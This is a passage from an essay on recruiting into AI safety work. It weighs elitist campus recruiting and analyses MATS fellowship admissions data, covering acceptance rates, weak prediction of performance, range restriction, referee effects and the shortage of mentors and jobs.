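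The MIT students in the 2020 survey seem to have managed without much help from a local group. But they lived in one of the world's main centres for AI research, so they are a poor guide to what a student in Mississippi would do. The Olympiad study suggests that able people's surroundings do matter, since contestants from poorer countries became mathematicians much less often than equally good contestants from rich ones.

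This premise is also in tension with the case for campus groups. If able people generally find AI safety without help, able students at Harvard would too, and the groups there add few people to the field. If able people often need a push, the field loses those who study where nobody provides one.

Defenders of recruiting at prestigious campuses can drop the claim that other people will find their own way and argue only that helping a Harvard student takes fewer resources than helping an equally able student elsewhere. The field would then be accepting the loss of some able people because it has too few organisers to prevent it. This was a good argument when a few dozen people worked on AI safety. It is weaker now that Kairos has $50 million, and online courses and remote camps can reach people individually without needing many of them on one campus.

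### The argument about elitism

Some critics within effective altruism also object that people recruited from the same 10 or 20 universities are likely to think alike. They share a generation, a culture and often a social class, and few of them have lived with the problems they want to solve. The usual reply is that a group's habits of discussion matter more than where its members studied. People from forty different universities will also think alike if they all read the same syllabus and seek money from the same funder. This seems right for AI safety, where a small number of grantmakers and companies probably narrow opinion more than universities do. But people from elsewhere may at least bring objections that the syllabus leaves out.

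Class is hard to separate from prestige in England, as it is in America. Oxford advises undergraduates not to rely on paid work during term, and its student newspaper, *Cherwell*, found that only 20% of Oxford students had jobs, against 57% nationally. Rents in the city are among the highest in the country. Many students from poor families attend, but others must choose a cheaper university where they can work. A recruiter who visits only Oxford will meet few of these other students, however able they are.

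Critics also worry that a movement resembling a club for Ivy League graduates may put off officials, voters and potential recruits, and that hearing that a select few will have most of the impact discourages people. Defenders answer that it makes sense to persuade people with money, connections and a famous degree first, because they can often do more good with the same effort, and that choosing where to recruit is not a judgement of anyone's worth. Neither side has measured how many people the image has driven away.

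Another objection is that admission to a prestigious university selects for academic ability and ambition, but not for wanting to help others or for willingness to take an unusual path. Students who have spent years collecting credentials may prefer safer careers in law or finance. In 2022, two organisers accepted most of this objection, but still thought elitism was useful for choosing senior staff and co-founders, though unhelpful for entry-level jobs. One of their examples of an elite graduate with a large positive impact was Sam Bankman-Fried, an MIT graduate. His company FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

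Campus groups do have a partial answer, because joining is voluntary. Someone who gives up an evening a week to read about AI risk has already shown some interest in it, but so has someone who takes an online course after work. Taking the online course may be the stronger sign of interest, because it offers fewer chances to make friends and less free food.

A researcher at Rethink Priorities disagreed with the two organisers about when prestige is useful. He argued that a university's name is relatively more useful for judging entry-level applicants, who have little else to show, than senior applicants, whose past work and references an employer can judge directly. He also thought it was wrong to steer talented people from ordinary universities into junior jobs at organisations that would never promote them. If those organisations wouldn't promote them, he thought they would do better to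 build a reputation at a large technology company or in graduate school and come back later.

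## How selective fellowships choose, and whom they may turn away

The field can lose able people because recruiters never reach them or because programmes reject them. Rejections should be easier to study, since fellowships keep records of everyone who applied. In 31 unsigned analyses, apparently written to help plan its own admissions, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, which means it rejected about 19 in every 20 applicants. Applications seem to be a fairly poor guide to how well fellows do once they arrive, so many of the rejected applicants would probably have done well.

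The analyses are on a public website and are dated 10 May 2026, but they read like a working document. Their summaries sometimes contradict their tables, which are the safer guide. In one table, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree falls from 44% to 35% over five cohorts, but the summary below it describes the share as having grown. None of the tables includes a measure of university prestige, so they can't show whether graduates of little-known universities were more likely to be rejected. Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have published comparable data on their own fellowships.

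### How MATS chooses

Applicants for the MATS cohort starting in January 2027 filled in a general form, took a 20-minute reasoning test, wrote two answers of a few hundred words and named two referees. Those who want to do experimental work then take one or two tests of research judgement and technical skill, and the coding test alone lasts three to five hours. Applicants who get through apply to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors often interview applicants and set further tests, and then they rank the people they want. MATS makes offers based on these rankings and the applicants' own preferences.

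MATS also chooses its mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, staff listed about 100 people with experience in the field and invited 30 of them to be advisers, and 12 agreed. The advisers rated would-be mentors, and the mentors chose the fellows. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". The arrangement is sensible because staff can't be experts in every branch of the subject, but at each step people already in the field choose others they think are good. MATS took some lower-rated mentors, partly to offset possible biases among its advisers.

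MATS has become harder to get into. In an older online comment, Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. In later advice to applicants, MATS gives the rate as 4–7%, and the summer 2026 figures work out to 5.5%.

In summer 2026 a language model did much of the early sorting, screening out people who clearly fell short and scoring the rest. The several hundred highest scorers went on to the mentors. According to the formula in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, research skills made up 50% of the score for experimental work, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience counted in full if directly relevant to the applicant's chosen streams, at 85% if in a neighbouring area, and at 60% if distant. A physicist with an excellent research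 record could thus get the same research score as a machine-learning student whose record was 60% as good.

Discounting distant experience is understandable in a programme of ten or twelve weeks, which leaves little time to learn a new subject. But MATS says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", and it welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. The discount would have counted against these people. MATS also prefers fellows to attend in person and allows remote participation only in exceptional cases.

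### What became of the people who got in

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines the two groups when it reports that 78% were working on alignment.

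About 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share of alumni working on alignment would be 36% if none of them did and 90% if all of them did. People who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the true share is likely to be somewhat below 78%. The independent researchers are also hard to classify, because anyone can use that label, and some may have had good grants while others were between jobs.

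A doctorate was not essential. Of the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. According to MATS, between 35% and 44% of applicants to the sixth to ninth cohorts had only a bachelor's. The two sets of figures cover different years, but they don't suggest that mentors avoided people without a graduate degree. About 2% of these applicants, or nearly 100 people, had never been to college. MATS doesn't say whether any of them got in.

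MATS now says on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That is slightly lower than the 80% it reported for alumni from before 2025, but the newer group includes people who had finished only months earlier, and fellows can take a while to settle into work. About five months after the London extension that began in spring 2024, MATS collected information from 18 of the participants. About 11 had full-time jobs in AI safety and three had no job, although the extension is for fellows who did well in the main programme.

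Mentors' forecasts were also cautious. The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 fellows. At its end, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team in that time, according to MATS.

In the hand-checked profiles of 647 fellows from nine programmes, only 80 people (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand. For MATS the share was 15.1%. SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA might be expected to feed MATS. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If nobody appears twice, these 29 people are about 13% of the 218 MATS fellows in the data.

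The remote programmes therefore supply only a few fellows. The true number is probably higher than the count, since people may not list a part-time online project on a professional profile. The count also left out reading groups and online courses, so a fellow with no earlier fellowship may still have been through BlueDot or a campus group.

### Whether an application predicts performance

Mentors rate each MATS fellow on knowledge of the subject, research, understanding of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS compared the average of these ratings with information from the fellow's application, such as test scores, level of education and reviewers' scores. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that the application accounted for, which would be 100% if applications predicted ratings perfectly. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* is the source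 of the last two columns, which cover a coding test.

| Cohort | Fellows compared | Variation in ratings explained by application | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding test and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 71% | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 70% | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 78% | +0.02 |

Even these modest percentages are too high, because with so few fellows some agreement between applications and ratings will arise by luck. The analysis of the seventh cohort seems to have used five features of the application. Five random numbers per fellow would on average explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people, so the 8% is no better than chance. The other two analyses seem to have used nine features, in which case the usual correction reduces 34% to about 23% and 26% to about 12%.

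The ratings are an imperfect measure. A fellow's four ratings tended to rise and fall together, which MATS interprets as mentors forming one overall impression and marking everything in line with it. The average was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in every cohort, which leaves little room to distinguish a good fellow from a very good one. Ratings also depend partly on the mentor's mood and on how well the project went, which no application form could predict.

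The coding test is the clearest case of a measure that predicted admission but not performance. Applicants who got in usually scored higher than those who didn't, but fellows' scores had almost no relationship with their mentors' ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

Reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent of the useful signals. Fellows who had already published tended to get better ratings and to publish more afterwards. A publication record probably partly reflects ability, but a student also needs a supervisor and time to produce a paper. This measure would therefore underrate someone who could do good research but hasn't had the chance.

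### The applicants nobody rated

Mentors can only rate the people MATS admitted, which weakens all of these findings. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Suppose that across all 2,200 applicants, coding test scores had a correlation of 0.5 with how well people would do in the fellowship, which would make the test useful. If MATS then admitted the 120 people with the highest scores, their scores would all be similar, and the correlation among them would be only about 0.2. With 57 fellows, the margin of error on a correlation is around 0.27 either way, so MATS could easily miss the relationship.

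MATS didn't admit people on the coding test alone, which further distorts the correlation. An applicant admitted despite a poor score must have impressed somebody in another way, perhaps with a strong paper. Fellows with low scores would then tend to have other strengths, which could push the correlation to zero or below even if coding skill helps everyone. So the test may add little to what MATS already knows about the people it admits, but this doesn't show that the low scorers it rejected would have done just as well.

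The overall score from summer 2026 shows the same effect. MATS reports that when an applicant ranked by a mentor was compared with one no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time across the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among applicants who reached the mentors. The 82% is partly circular, because low scores kept some applicants from reaching a mentor, so no mentor could rank them.

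The effective altruism group at Yale had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It interviewed 151 applicants for its fellowship over five rounds between 2018 and 2020, and found that interview scores did little to predict how the fellows turned out. When a commenter asked about range restriction, Yale EA agreed that it was a concern, particularly for autumn 2018 and summer 2020, when it interviewed 37 and 40 people for about 15 places. In the two spring rounds it interviewed 22 people each time and admitted most of them, so the fellows' scores varied more. But the least interested people had already dropped out, because everyone interviewed had filled in a form, done some reading and turned up. The organisers decided that their scores hadn't helped them choose among people who were already keen, but they didn't advise other groups to stop selecting.

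With so few places, even a good selection method turns away many of the best applicants. If scores and later performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all 2,200 applicants, the 120 admitted would include only about 30 of the 120 best. Even with a correlation of 0.7, which is higher than most hiring methods achieve, MATS would turn away about 72 of the 120 best. It would have little reason to notice that it had missed them, because most of the fellows it admitted would be good.

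These calculations exaggerate the harm somewhat. The people admitted would usually be nearly as good as those they displaced, and people whom MATS rejects may get into another fellowship or can apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 15.2% of returning applicants for summer 2026 were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. About a quarter of the applicants had applied before. MATS says on its website that people routinely get in after applying numerous times.

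Returning applicants may do better because they have learned more in the meantime, or because weaker applicants don't try again. Either way, a single rejection is weak evidence about a person. A student whose friends were rejected and later got in is likely to know this, but one who applied alone from a university with no AI safety group may take the rejection as final.

### References from people in the field

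MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* groups summer 2026 applicants' referees by where they work and counts how many applicants with each type of referee made at least one stream's list.

| Referee's workplace | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with one | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
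| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Having a referee at an AI safety organisation made the most difference. Of the applicants who had one, 19.6% were ranked, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't. This comparison is a little unfair because the second group includes about 400 people with no referee on record, almost none of whom were ranked. Leaving them out raises that group's rate to about 8.9%, which is still less than half of 19.6%.

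A reference like this is partly evidence of ability, because the referee has watched the applicant work and knows what the job requires. But it also shows that the applicant has had the chance to work with such a person, which is much easier to arrange in Berkeley or London than in Lagos. MATS should keep using references if they mainly provide information about ability, but if they mainly reflect whom applicants have met, MATS is partly selecting people for where they live.

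The only direct test, reported in MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, is small. In the ninth cohort, 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for 54 without one. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions of the ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account. Like the other comparisons, this one is affected by range restriction, since fellows without such a referee may have had to be stronger in other ways to get in. It is weak evidence that MATS could rely less on insider references without choosing worse fellows.

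Applicants don't need an insider reference to be ranked. Of the 189 applicants whom at least one stream ranked, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation. People can also earn such a reference remotely, for example from a SPAR mentor, although SPAR is also competitive. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The MATS analyses don't seem to record where applicants or referees live, so they don't measure the effect of distance itself.

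Other parts of the application may favour insiders more subtly. Applicants had to put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference one. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose order was closest to the reference, and 3.8% in the fifth whose order was furthest from it. The number of kinds of AI safety programme that applicants had previously joined made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked them.

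A low score on the risk question may mean that an applicant hasn't thought about AI safety, and if so, it's a fair reason to prefer someone else. Applicants can learn the usual view from free online reading, wherever they live. But the question could also penalise people who know the arguments and disagree with them, and a field with few funders and training programmes may need some people like that.

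Applicants also did worse when software flagged more of their text as AI-written. MATS recommends a clearer policy on AI use, partly for fairness. People writing in a second language have more reason to ask a chatbot to correct their English, so an unstated penalty would probably affect them more.

### Too few mentors and too few junior jobs

MATS's interviews with employers and funders in late 2025 pointed to a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, but its own figures seem to contradict this. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to have room for 80. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants and MATS made about 120 offers.

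The two findings are compatible, because mentoring a fellow is much easier than employing someone. A mentor typically supervises a fellow for about three months, while MATS pays the stipend and provides housing, an office and research managers. An employer has to fund a salary and supervise the person for years. The advisers also didn't rate some of the 87 applicants highly, and MATS wrote in its 2024 survey report that mentors with little time or experience were generally less useful to fellows. So there are enough willing mentors for more fellowships, but perhaps not enough good ones, and certainly not enough jobs for everyone the fellowships train.

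Money and bureaucracy limit jobs as well. MATS found that some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but were prevented by internal rules on staff numbers. In the 2024 alumni survey, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, had found living on short grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that a career in the field would do much good.

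MATS nevertheless expanded from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. At 120 people each, that would be 360 fellows a year, more than half the number of technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. This should make it easier for people from little-known universities to get a fellowship, but it won't help them get jobs unless the number of jobs grows too. Until it does, much of the benefit of reaching overlooked people must come from filling the same jobs with better researchers, which would still be very valuable if the best researchers are far better than the rest.

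Employers also told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They wanted fellows to leave with a structured evaluation from a mentor whose standards they knew. This would help someone whose university lecturers are unknown to employers, provided that she gets into a fellowship first. Some employers suggested four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. An applicant without well-known referees would have a better chance in a trial than on paper, though she might need a visa and four weeks off work to attend.
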